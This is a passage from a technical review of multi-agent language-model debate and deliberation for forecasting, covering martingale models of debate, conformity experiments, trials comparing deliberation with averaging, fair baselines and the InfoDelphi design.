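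### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, modeled a debate between copies of one language model. Each agent's belief consists of a weight for every possible answer. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong ones gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent draws an answer at random, in proportion to its weights.
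2. Each agent counts how often each answer occurs among the agents it can see, including itself.
3. It adds these counts to its weights, which then determine its next answer.

Suppose five such agents all see one another. On average three of them answer correctly, so the weights grow from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4, and the probability of a right answer is still 0.6. If all five happen to be right, it rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. More generally, take an agent whose weights add up to S and whose belief in the right answer is p. If it sees n answers from agents whose average belief is q, its expected belief after the round is

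$$E[p']=\frac{Sp+nq}{S+n}$$

This equals p when q equals p, which means that the agents an agent listens to are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. This is the symmetry condition. Copies of one model that all see the same answers meet it in every round, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

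The average belief stays constant, but the agents' errors do not stay independent. Suppose three agents are each independently right with probability 0.6. A majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, because all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%. Now suppose the agents keep copying randomly chosen members until they all agree, and only then vote. If two agents start out right, the group settles on the right answer only two thirds of the time, whereas an immediate vote would always have been right. If one agent starts out right, the group settles on the right answer a third of the time. Overall, the group is right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

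Copying also removes the entire gain from pooling probabilities. The three agents that forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a question that resolves yes have a mean forecast of 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. If they all copy one randomly chosen member, the pooled forecast is still 0.7 on average, but its expected squared error rises to 0.1167, the average of the members' individual squared errors. If each agent instead moved halfway to the mean, the pooled forecast would stay at 0.7.

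Choi and colleagues tested their account with five agents on seven benchmarks, mostly exam-style questions with known answers. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could see every answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

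The agents' average individual accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts, but the arithmetic results fit the theory less well. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic problems right and a vote of five got 99%, but after five rounds of debate the vote got only 67%. Random copying would have left the vote near 81%. Perhaps wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones, or the longer prompts confused a small model.

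### What breaks the symmetry

Debate can beat voting if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested how much this could help by using the answer key to stop any Qwen agent from changing a correct answer. Average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, six percentage points above voting. Real systems have no answer key, so later work looks for signals that can partly replace it.

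Sharing confidence may help agents converge on the right answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10. They proved that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents weight answers by confidence and confidence tracks correctness. For example, if 60% of answers are right, and average confidence is 8 for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, about 71% of the total weight falls on the right answer. If agents are just as confident when they are wrong, this advantage disappears, and if they are more confident when wrong, debate makes them worse. Language models are often overconfident, so the researchers trained their models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others.

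They also began the debate with a varied selection of five answers, chosen from ten, instead of five random ones. The debate is still a martingale, but at least one agent is more likely to start with the right answer. This happened in 91% of Qwen's debates, up from 79%, and in 90% of Llama's, up from 74%. Varied starting answers alone beat a plain vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, and in all 16 when combined with trained confidence. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, although similar training without the confidence signal did worse in 15 of the 16.

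The selection rule would need to change for forecasts. Ten probabilities may all differ, and choosing the five furthest apart favors outliers, which raises the average error along with the spread.

Agents can also judge arguments instead of just counting answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the model so that each agent adds some weight of its own after criticizing what it has read. If this critique favors the right answer by δ more than the agent's current belief does, the expected belief in that answer rises by δ/(S + C), where C is the total weight added in the round. Since S grows every round, the gains shrink. With S starting at 5, C at 6 and δ at 0.2, the first three rounds add 0.018, 0.012 and 0.009. Meanwhile, the answers become more correlated, which reduces the effective number of agents. This may be why debates often do best early on, as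 Dalkey's almanac groups did in their second round.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare the martingale with a more optimistic theory by Hu and colleagues, in which one strong correct answer can spread through the group. They argue that both can be true, because a correct answer spreads only if something makes it more convincing than the alternatives. In their system, one agent answers first and consults others only if it is uncertain.

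Whatever the mechanism, what matters is how often agents correct mistakes and how often they abandon right answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a break-even point. If a wrong agent becomes right with probability a in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b, then a round improves average accuracy only when accuracy is below

$$p^*=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose that in each round agents correct 30% of wrong answers and abandon 10% of right ones. Accuracy then rises if it starts below 75% and falls if it starts above. A panel that starts at 60% gains six points in the next round, while one that starts at 85% loses four, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to correct its answer as a right agent is to abandon its own. This is why discussion can help with hard questions and hurt with easy ones. The formula assumes that these two rates don't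 depend on how many peers are right, which the experiments on conformity contradict.

### What talking cannot add

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, makes a different argument, which applies to agents that receive evidence once and then respond only to one another's outputs. The evidence shapes the first answers, the first answers shape the second, and so on. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, each round of answers can contain no more information about the evidence than the round before, so later rounds cannot recover anything the first answers left out.

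Shin's bound has four conditions: the agents share one model, they get the evidence only at the start, each round depends only on the previous one, and the protocol combines the agents' outputs symmetrically. Many forecasting systems keep the documents in each agent's prompt, which breaks the second condition. Shin points out that agents can recover what earlier rounds dropped by returning to the evidence.

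The bound is about the evidence, but forecasters care about the outcome, for which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a corresponding limit. If no agent has private evidence that adds to what everyone has already read, the transcript of their discussion can't add information about the outcome, however long they talk. This holds even if the documents stay in the prompt. Agents that have all read the same ten articles can't learn what an eleventh reported by talking to each other. Agents with different articles can share what those articles contain, but the panel still can't learn more than its members' evidence contains.

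This limit applies to an ideal reasoner who draws every conclusion that the evidence supports. Language models miss some of those conclusions, so discussion may still help them. One agent may notice something in the shared prompt that others missed, such as a deadline that falls on a holiday or wording that excludes the most likely event. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, an agent can also improve by thinking longer or answering several times, and discussion is another way to use extra computation. So the information limit doesn't show whether debate or independent runs use that computation better.

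Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1-8B debate questions from a hard multiple-choice exam for three rounds. The debates got 56.7% of the questions right and used about 19,600 tokens (word fragments) per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy was within the margin of error, but all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, so unanimity after debate was not a reliable sign that an answer was right.

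### How often correct agents give way

Conformity experiments measure this pressure directly by showing a model scripted answers from supposed peers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it got right, this time telling it that its peers had chosen a particular answer, which was wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to that answer.

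| What the peers did | General exam | Hard science exam | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer was wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority was wrong and one peer was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four were wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four were wrong and said they were certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four were wrong and gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

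Some of the answers that the models abandoned were lucky guesses. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on the general exam and 34.4% on the science exam.

Models varied widely around these averages. On the general exam, the conformity rate with four wrong peers ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. More accurate models conformed less, but larger ones did not. Models also conformed most on the subjects where they were least accurate. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that conformity is highest where a model can't check the answer for itself. Forecasting agents may therefore be especially prone to conform, because they can't check whether a merger will close in March the way they can check arithmetic.

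An agent is sometimes right to give way to a majority. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on yes/no questions, and four equally good, independent peers all disagree with it. The peers then have a 77% chance of being right, so the agent should switch. If the four are copies of one another that always make the same mistakes, they count as one peer, and each side is equally likely to be right. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines conformity as giving the majority more weight than an agent's private evidence justifies, a definition that would also include the sensible switch. In most conformity experiments the peers are wrong by design, so the experiments measure how much influence a majority has but not whether following it was unreasonable.

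For this reason, Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often models that had started out wrong accepted a correct answer from unanimous peers. They did so 60% of the time on the general exam, 70% on the science exam and 94% on factual recall. Five instructions meant to make models more independent mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. On the general exam, the strongest made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers but also reject 15.3 points more of the corrections. Asking models to reason step by step before answering improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects such as math and physics where they could work out the answer, but made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall.

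### Majorities, confidence and names

Larger majorities usually have more influence. In one test in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B's conformity rate was 69.9% when six peers agreed with one another and 32.6% when only three did. But in another test, Qwen2-72B's rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of six peers disagreed with the others.

In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, claiming certainty made wrong peers less persuasive, while giving a short reason made them slightly more persuasive. This is compatible with the finding that calibrated confidence can improve a debate. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to claim certainty only when they were likely to be right, whereas the scripted peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment claimed it while they were wrong.

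AI agents are also more likely to adopt their peers' answer when the peers appear to belong to their own group rather than another. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabeled, 16.7% when labels put the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% when labels put them in another group. Even meaningless labels had an effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from Group Blue and 4.2% when it came from Group Green. When the labels named model families, the rates were 16.4% for the model's own family and 6.9% for another, though the increase over the unlabeled rate was not statistically significant.

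In this experiment, a correct peer did not reliably protect the model from conforming. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, the conformity rate was almost unchanged, at 16.4%, with a correct peer from that group, and rose to 21.4% with one from the other group. A correct dissenter did help in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, where the peers had no group labels.

Hiding names is an easy precaution, which *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes as a remedy both for deferring to others and for favoring one's own view. But anonymity removes only the effect of identity, and the 13.3% rate in Soffer and colleagues' experiment came from unlabeled peers. Asking the models to reason before answering cut that rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the labels.

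There is less evidence on whether giving a private first answer makes an agent less likely to change it later. *CONCAT* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models with confident first answers tended to resist other answers. This may only mean that models are confident about what they know. A fair test would compare agents that had written down an answer with otherwise identical agents that had not. The stronger argument for private first answers is that they give the organizer independent forecasts to pool if the later rounds go wrong.

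Real discussions can also favor the wrong side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of three to seven AI judges deliberated about scientific and technological claims. In panels without diversity, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the reverse. If agents are going to talk, this is a reason to prefer a mixed-model panel, in addition to its less correlated errors.

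### What may differ for probabilities

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, where an agent can only keep its answer or replace it. An agent giving a probability can instead move it gradually toward the others' forecasts, as members of Delphi panels do with their estimates, so conformity in forecasts may be more common but smaller at each step.

The harm also depends on which agents change their forecasts, as it did with Dalkey's holdouts and swingers. The rate at which agents switch answers on exams can't show whether agents with good forecasts will change theirs more than agents with bad ones.

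Confidence is also harder to separate from the answer in forecasting than on an exam. An agent can answer "B" with high or low confidence, but a forecast of 0.97 combines the answer and the confidence in one number. On the Trump–Putin meeting, the two agents that forecast 0.97 had counted a summit that was already over, so giving more weight to extreme forecasts would have favored their mistake.

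Many of the models in these experiments are also small or old compared with those in the best forecasting systems of 2026. Stronger models may be better at resisting other agents' answers, since accuracy and resistance were correlated on the exams, but that correlation was weak for factual recall. The most direct evidence about forecasting is Li and colleagues' finding that agents with identical evidence herded when they deliberated.

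### Warning signs to log

A system that stores every agent's forecast after every round can check for collapse. The quickest check is the ratio of the spread after discussion to the spread before it:

$$R_t=\frac{\sum_q V_{q,t}}{\sum_q V_{q,0}}$$

Here $V_{q,t}$ is the variance of the panel's forecasts on question q after round t, and round 0 is the private forecast. Adding up the variances across questions before dividing prevents a few questions with almost no initial disagreement from dominating the result. The ratio does not depend on outcomes, so a designer can compute it on the day of the forecast.

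A low ratio is a reason to check the transcript for new facts or arguments, but it doesn't prove collapse. The Sabrina Carpenter panel, for example, had a ratio below 0.02 and was right to converge. The ratio also has to be compared with that of a control group of agents that revise alone. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, such a group would have had a ratio of about 0.56.

Error correlation by round is more informative but requires many resolved questions, and it can rise for good reasons. The three agents described earlier had an error correlation of 0.83, mainly because of luck, and a pooled Brier score of 0.107. If a good discussion halves their misjudgments and keeps those misjudgments independent, the correlation rises to 0.91, but the pooled score improves to 0.103. If the agents instead all adopt one member's forecast, the correlation rises to 1 and the score worsens to 0.12.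 A rising correlation is a sign of collapse only if the pooled score fails to improve, so the log should show both for every round.

The third measure compares harmful revisions with helpful ones. For exam questions, this means counting moves from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For forecasts, adding up the changes in squared error, separately for revisions that helped and revisions that hurt, is better than counting how often agents cross 50%, which would miss most of what happens. On a question that resolves no, a move from 0.95 to 0.55 cuts the squared error by 0.60 without crossing 50%, while a move from 0.55 to 0.45 crosses it but cuts the error by only 0.10.

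Questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no should also have separate totals. If only 23% resolve yes, as in the Polymarket set, a panel that lowers every forecast after discussion will make more helpful moves than harmful ones, even if the discussion added no information about any particular question.

A final control is to replace the peers' messages with messages about a different question. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's exam test, agents that read such irrelevant messages got 55.0% of the questions right, compared with 56.7% for agents in a real debate. If a forecasting panel's scores change as little, its agents gain almost nothing from what their peers write.

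## Whether deliberation beats averaging in forecasting trials

When copies of one model debate exam questions, they do little better than a vote on their first answers. Few trials have tested whether this also holds for forecasts of real events. The most direct is reported in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*. Paul Schneider and Amalie Schramm had panels of three agents forecast alone, then again after reading one another's answers, and compared the median forecasts from the two rounds.

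### One exchange of forecasts and reasons

The trial used all 202 resolved yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. In the first round, each agent wrote down what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out yes and one way it could turn out no, and then gave a probability. In the second round, each agent saw the other two agents' probabilities and reasoning. It was told to look for evidence it hadn't considered, but not to feel obliged to change its forecast.

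The researchers varied who was on the panel and what the agents read. Mixed panels had one GPT-5, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one Gemini 2.5 Pro, while same-model panels had three copies of one of these models. For each question, Gemini condensed forecasters' public comments on Metaculus into three separate pieces. Either every agent read all three pieces, or each agent read a different one.

| Panel and evidence | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
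|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, shared evidence | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed, divided evidence | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same model, shared evidence | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model, divided evidence | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

A fall of 0.020 means the panel typically put about 2% more probability on the right answer, such as 61.2% instead of 60%. The Brier score for mixed panels with shared evidence improved from 0.162 to 0.153.

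Schneider and Schramm conclude that deliberation may help when the models differ, but the evidence is suggestive but thin. With four comparisons, the usual correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the best result doesn't meet it. The claim is also about the difference between mixed and same-model panels, which can't be established by showing that only one kind improved significantly. That difference is 0.040 with shared evidence and 0.030 with divided evidence, with p-values of about 0.01 and 0.27 if the two kinds of panel are treated as independent.

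The same-model panels provide stronger evidence that copies gain nothing from an exchange than that it harms them. With shared evidence, almost all of the worsening came from the Gemini panels, whose log loss rose by 0.052. Log loss rose by 0.009 for GPT-5 and fell by 0.002 for Claude. Each figure is based on only 67 or 68 questions, and none is statistically significant. For same-model panels as a whole, the 95% interval with shared evidence excludes improvements greater than about 0.007. With divided evidence, the interval includes improvements of up to 0.035.

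The trial was also meant to test whether agents benefit from pooling what they have read, but agents given all three pieces of reading showed no statistically significant improvement over agents given none. Mixed panels whose members each saw one piece started out slightly more accurate than those whose members saw all three. One question was whether new claims for US unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a week in June. One piece reported that claims had just reached 247,000, the second described a weakening labor market, and the third listed the states where claims had risen most. Only the first comes close to answering the question, and even that may have added little to what a good forecaster would assume. If the pieces contained little useful information, the trial can't show how much pooling information helps.

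### How many questions such a trial needs

The two mixed-panel results have nearly the same size but very different p-values, because the changes varied more from question to question when the agents had read different things. For a comparison of the same panel before and after deliberation, the number of questions needed is roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is the true average change, s is the standard deviation of the change across questions, 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 5%, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of crossing it. With shared evidence, s was 0.117 and δ was 0.020, which gives about 270 questions. With divided evidence, s was 0.237 and δ was 0.022, which gives about 910.

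So the trial was somewhat too small for the first comparison and much too small for the second. If deliberation really improves log loss by 0.022 when agents have read different things, a trial with 202 questions would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A tournament of this size would have to run four or five times to supply the 910 questions needed. Halving the improvement to be detected quadruples the number of questions required, so detecting an improvement of 0.010 instead of 0.020 with shared evidence would take almost 1,100 questions.

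Running each panel several times on the same questions and averaging the results would reduce s a little, since some of the variation comes from randomness in the models' answers. Repeated runs can't replace new questions, because the effect of deliberation also differs between questions.

### A short chat that ends in consensus

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues adapted the procedure that Navajas and colleagues had used with groups of people in Buenos Aires. Each AI group had three small models, one each of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

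1. Each agent answers privately and writes a short justification.
2. The three agents enter a simulated chat room, where each writes one short message per round, in random order, for up to ten rounds. They see their own first answer but not the others' answers, unless the others mention them. The chat ends when all three state the same value.
3. Each agent reads the whole chat and answers privately again. It may keep its first answer, adopt the consensus or give a new one.

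In one study, agents estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from each of 14 photographs. The average of a group's three first answers was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the consensus the group reached after chatting was off by a factor of about 2.5. Agents that saw the others' numbers without chatting also improved, but less, so something in the conversation helped beyond the numbers.

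In another trial, the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which the conference had rejected. The consensus ratings matched the conference's decisions better than the average of the private ratings did. This is a weaker test of accuracy, since human reviewers make mistakes and some of the papers may have been in the models' training data.

The final private answers kept the gain in accuracy, and for the jars they were at least as accurate as the consensus on every photograph. But they restored little independence. On 82 of the 100 papers, the private ratings after the chat matched the agreed value, so pooling one such group's final answers mostly counts one answer three times.

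The study closest to ordinary forecasting covered the 2026 football World Cup. Before each round, the agents forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches, 44 events in all. They had no search tools, and their training data ended before the draw. For each event, the researchers compared the probabilities for the team that Polymarket favored. Averaging the consensus forecasts from four groups of agents gave a lower error than averaging the twelve private forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gives a p-value of 0.0016.

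This is good evidence that the chat improved these forecasts, but it doesn't show how. Polymarket's favorites won 35 of the 44 events. If the chat had only made every group more confident in the favorite, accuracy would have improved on 35 events and worsened on 9, which isn't far from what happened. Suppose the private forecasts gave every favorite 60% and the consensus forecasts gave it 65%. The Brier score would fall by 0.017 even if no agent had learned which favorites were vulnerable. In a tournament with more upsets, the added confidence would have made the forecasts worse. The change in format alone could have raised confidence, because the agents first divided 100 points among all the teams but then had to agree on one winner and its probability. Comparing the consensus with private averages moved away from 50% by a fixed rule would show whether the agents learned something from the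 chat or only became more confident.

The deliberating crowd was also not significantly different from Polymarket, even though the market's prices reflected a year of news the models had never seen. The gap between the private averages and the market was not quite significant either (p = 0.067). Forty-four events are too few to rule out a modest lead for the market over either crowd.

### Why the largest z-values mean the least

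Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also report a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸¹ for the World Cup, with a z-value of 19.1. A z-value measures how far a result lies from what chance would produce, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant. As in the Buenos Aires study, the z-value comes from resampling the answers already collected. The test compares the errors of simulated deliberating crowds with those of simulated independent crowds.

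The trouble is that researchers can simulate as many crowds as they like. If N simulated crowds of each kind go into the test and every deliberating crowd beats every independent one, z is approximately

$$z\approx\sqrt{1.5N}$$

The formula gives 12 for 100 crowds of each kind, 19 for 250 and 55 for 2,000. It does not include the size of the improvement or the number of football matches. The reported values are 19.4 for the jars, 19.35 for the papers and 19.1 for the World Cup. Their similarity across such different tasks suggests that they mostly reflect the number of crowds drawn.

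The test on individual groups, with a z-value of 4.03 for the World Cup, has a milder form of the same problem. It treats 175 groups as separate evidence, although about four of them forecast each event and one surprising result affects all four. The event-level test treats each event as one observation, so it is the closest to a test of whether the chat would help on new events. It still slightly overstates the evidence, because the same teams appear in several matches. The researchers point out that more draws can make any true difference look arbitrarily significant, and they base their claims on paired comparisons.

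### Copies of one model, and the best model alone

When three copies of one model discussed the jars, their consensus was no more accurate than the average of their first answers. This held for all three models, and the data favored no effect over some effect by factors of about 4 to 6. On the 20 papers on which the researchers repeated the test, same-model groups again did not improve significantly, while mixed groups did. There was no such test for the World Cup, so for forecasts of real events, the evidence against same-model deliberation still comes mainly from the 202 Metaculus questions.

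This fits the theory of debate, in which copies of the same model gain nothing on average because they are all equally likely to be right. In a mixed group, some members are better than others at a given task, and the group gains if the weaker ones revise their forecasts more. If this is what happened, the chat partly served to give the best model more weight.

The best model alone often did better than the group. The average of Gemini's first answers beat the deliberating crowd on the jars and the World Cup, and the average of Claude's beat it on the papers. All three differences were statistically significant. Gemini alone was also level with Polymarket on the World Cup. But the researchers identified these winners afterwards, and the ranking changed with the task. On the papers, Gemini did worse than the deliberating crowd. They conclude that deliberation is useful because it doesn't require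 anyone to know the best model in advance. That argument is strongest for a new kind of question. For someone who has already scored the models on a few hundred similar questions, a better baseline for the panel is the model that did best on them.

### A supervisor that investigates disagreements

In the designs described so far, every agent reads the others and may lose its independence. The system in *AIA Forecaster* avoids this by adding a separate supervisor agent. Ten forecasting agents first search for news and answer independently. The supervisor then reads their reasoning and looks for points on which they disagree, such as the base rate for an event or whether something has already happened. It runs its own searches to settle them, then proposes a new forecast and reports how confident it is that the change is in the right direction. If its confidence is high, the new forecast replaces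 the mean of the ten. Otherwise the system keeps the mean.

The developers compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 ForecastBench questions, before any recalibration.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor with searches | 0.1125 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor without searches | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |

A supervisor that only read ten forecasts and the arguments for them, then wrote its own forecast, did worse than simple averaging. The developers found from its reasoning that it gave too much weight to outliers.

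The searching supervisor beat the mean by only 0.0015. The developers twice measured the score of a single forecast drawn at random from the ten, and the two results, 0.1182 and 0.1199, differed by slightly more than that. This doesn't prove that the supervisor's gain is noise, because scores based on one draw vary more than scores based on ten. Leaked answers, which the developers found in a few of the system's search results, could also explain the gain. Learning the answers to about seven typical questions out of the 498 would be enough, and a supervisor that runs extra searches has more chances to find leaked answers.

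It is also unclear which part of the design helped. The successful supervisor could search, and the system discarded its forecast when it was unsure. The supervisor that only read had neither advantage. A supervisor that couldn't search but deferred to the mean when unsure might have closed much of the gap. Deferring to the mean takes little computation and limits the damage from a bad judgment, so it is worth testing by itself.

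### Delphi with personas

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the full Delphi procedure in *Scalable Delphi*. Five copies of one model play experts with different backgrounds, and a mediator agent summarizes their estimates and arguments between rounds. When the panels predicted how well AI agents would do on cybersecurity tests, their estimates correlated with known results at 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. But those accuracy tests used a single round without feedback, so they show that the models estimate well from good briefing material, but not that Delphi improves their estimates.

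The researchers did use feedback when they repeated three studies of human experts, but most of the quantities in those studies have no observable true value. The feedback visibly produced agreement. In a study of ransomware attacks, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 points after the mediator's summary. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread.

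One item in that study shows how a panel can lead a member to abandon a correct reading of the question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The panel was meant to estimate the average payment among those who pay, but the wording was ambiguous. Four of the five Claude personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the item as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher, the fifth persona cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side." In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one persona with the intended reading kept its answer and explained why the others might be lower.

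Once the researchers clarified the wording, every persona in both panels started within 6% of $550,000, so more discussion was the wrong remedy for this disagreement. If one answer is three times as high as the rest, an organizer should first check whether the agents are answering the same question.

### What a fair baseline is

Deliberation uses more resources than averaging, so a fair test compares it with what the same resources could achieve without deliberation. In the main trials, the baseline had fewer resources.

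| Design | Model calls per question | Baseline in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange among three agents | 6 | 3 private forecasts |
| Chat among three agents (World Cup) | 6 to 33 | 3 private forecasts |
| Ten agents and a searching supervisor | 10 agents' searches and forecasts, plus the supervisor's | 10 private forecasts |
| Two-round Delphi with five personas | 11 | No accuracy comparison |

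The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, because agents that deliberate read more in each call. In one of their replications, Lorenz and Fritz got five estimates from 55 calls to GPT-5.1 for $1.69, or 34 cents per estimate. In the ransomware study, where the personas carried long histories from one item to the next, 100 calls cost $10.94 with the same model and $75.59 with Claude Opus 4.1.

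Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as a debate. With n agents and T rounds, where each agent reads its original prompt and the others' latest messages, it is

$$k=nT+(T-1)\,n(n-1)\,r$$

where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the agent writes itself. For three agents and one exchange, T is 2 and k is 6 + 6r. If half of the tokens are the agent's own, the exchange costs as much as nine private forecasts. If the agents read long documents and write little, so that r is 0.1, it costs as much as 6.6.

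Whether deliberation wins can depend on how many answers the baseline gets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published multi-agent studies and found 123 comparisons in which the system beat one answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single agent could also answer repeatedly. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with 23 small models. Three agents that debated for three rounds beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of four reasoning tests, but they never beat a vote on nine independent answers. On a common-sense test, the vote won by 2.3 points.

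A trial can still be informative in one direction when its baseline used more or fewer resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is that a gain counts in favor of communication only if the baseline used at least as many resources, while a failure to gain counts against it only if the baseline used no more. The same-model panels on Metaculus questions count against deliberation because their six calls did no better than the baseline's three. The supervisor that couldn't search also counts against it. The gains of the mixed panels, the World Cup groups and the searching supervisor still need a test against an alternative that uses as many resources.

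The mixed panels' Brier score improved by 0.009 after an exchange, and extra forecasts alone probably wouldn't match that. In the AIA data, averaging ten runs instead of one improved the score by 0.004 to 0.006, and most of that came from the first few runs. At that rate, going from three runs to nine would improve it by only about 0.001, though this comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. A second chance to think could also explain the gain, because the second round asked each agent to review its own reasoning as well as the others'. This is less likely, since the same-model panels had that chance too and didn't improve, but a direct test would have agents revise alone.

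The spare calls could also go to different models rather than repeated runs of the same ones. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, averaged answers to eight estimation problems without letting models interact. Averaging thirty runs of one model sometimes didn't reduce the error. On one stock-price question, Claude's average was off by 22.55%, the same as its typical single answer, because all its errors were in the same direction. Across the eight problems, the average error was 22% for a mixture of three models with ten runs each, compared with 29% for thirty runs of GPT-5, 32% for Claude and 61% for Gemini. The mixture's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini depends on one question, about the cost of rebuilding New York's subway. Without that question, the mixture's average error was 15%, about the same as GPT-5's, while Claude's was 30% and Gemini's was 12%. Trials should therefore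 compare a mixed panel that deliberates with both a mixed panel that doesn't and the best single model.

Giving deliberation and averaging the same evidence matters as much as giving them the same number of calls. If the supervisor can search after reading ten forecasts, the baseline should include an extra agent that runs the same number of searches and makes its own forecast without seeing the others. If agents exchange documents, as they did in the study by Li and colleagues, one baseline should give every agent all of the documents from the start. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether the agents gained from talking or from reading more.

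*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) came close to this standard. It compared five ways of coordinating agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 Polymarket questions that had resolved after the model's training data ended. Every design had the same tools and prompt template, and none could search the web, but the total number of tokens differed. No difference between any two designs remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the variation matched what Schneider and Schramm found in same-model panels with shared evidence, 100 questions would reliably reveal only changes in log loss of about 0.054 or more, which is over twice the gain that their mixed panels achieved.

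## Giving agents different evidence and controlling what they exchange

Under Shin's limit, agents that discuss only evidence they have all read can learn little from one another. Li and colleagues therefore gave each agent some documents that the others hadn't seen. Their system, InfoDelphi, lets agents exchange reasons and documents but not probabilities.

### How InfoDelphi works

In the main experiments, the panel was three copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with up to 20 documents per question.

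1. The system ranks the documents by how well their words match the question, using a standard search formula called BM25.
2. The top half goes into a pool that every agent reads.
3. The system deals out the rest one at a time, in rank order, like cards. With 20 documents, ten go into the pool and the agents get four, three and three of their own.
4. Each agent privately estimates a base rate, adjusts it for concrete, dated evidence, and gives a probability with reasons. It has to cite the documents it relies on.
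5. Each agent receives the others' reasons, but not their probabilities or yes/no verdicts. If someone cites a private document, everyone gets that document in full.
6. Each agent makes a new forecast, and the system averages the three before a final shrinkage step.

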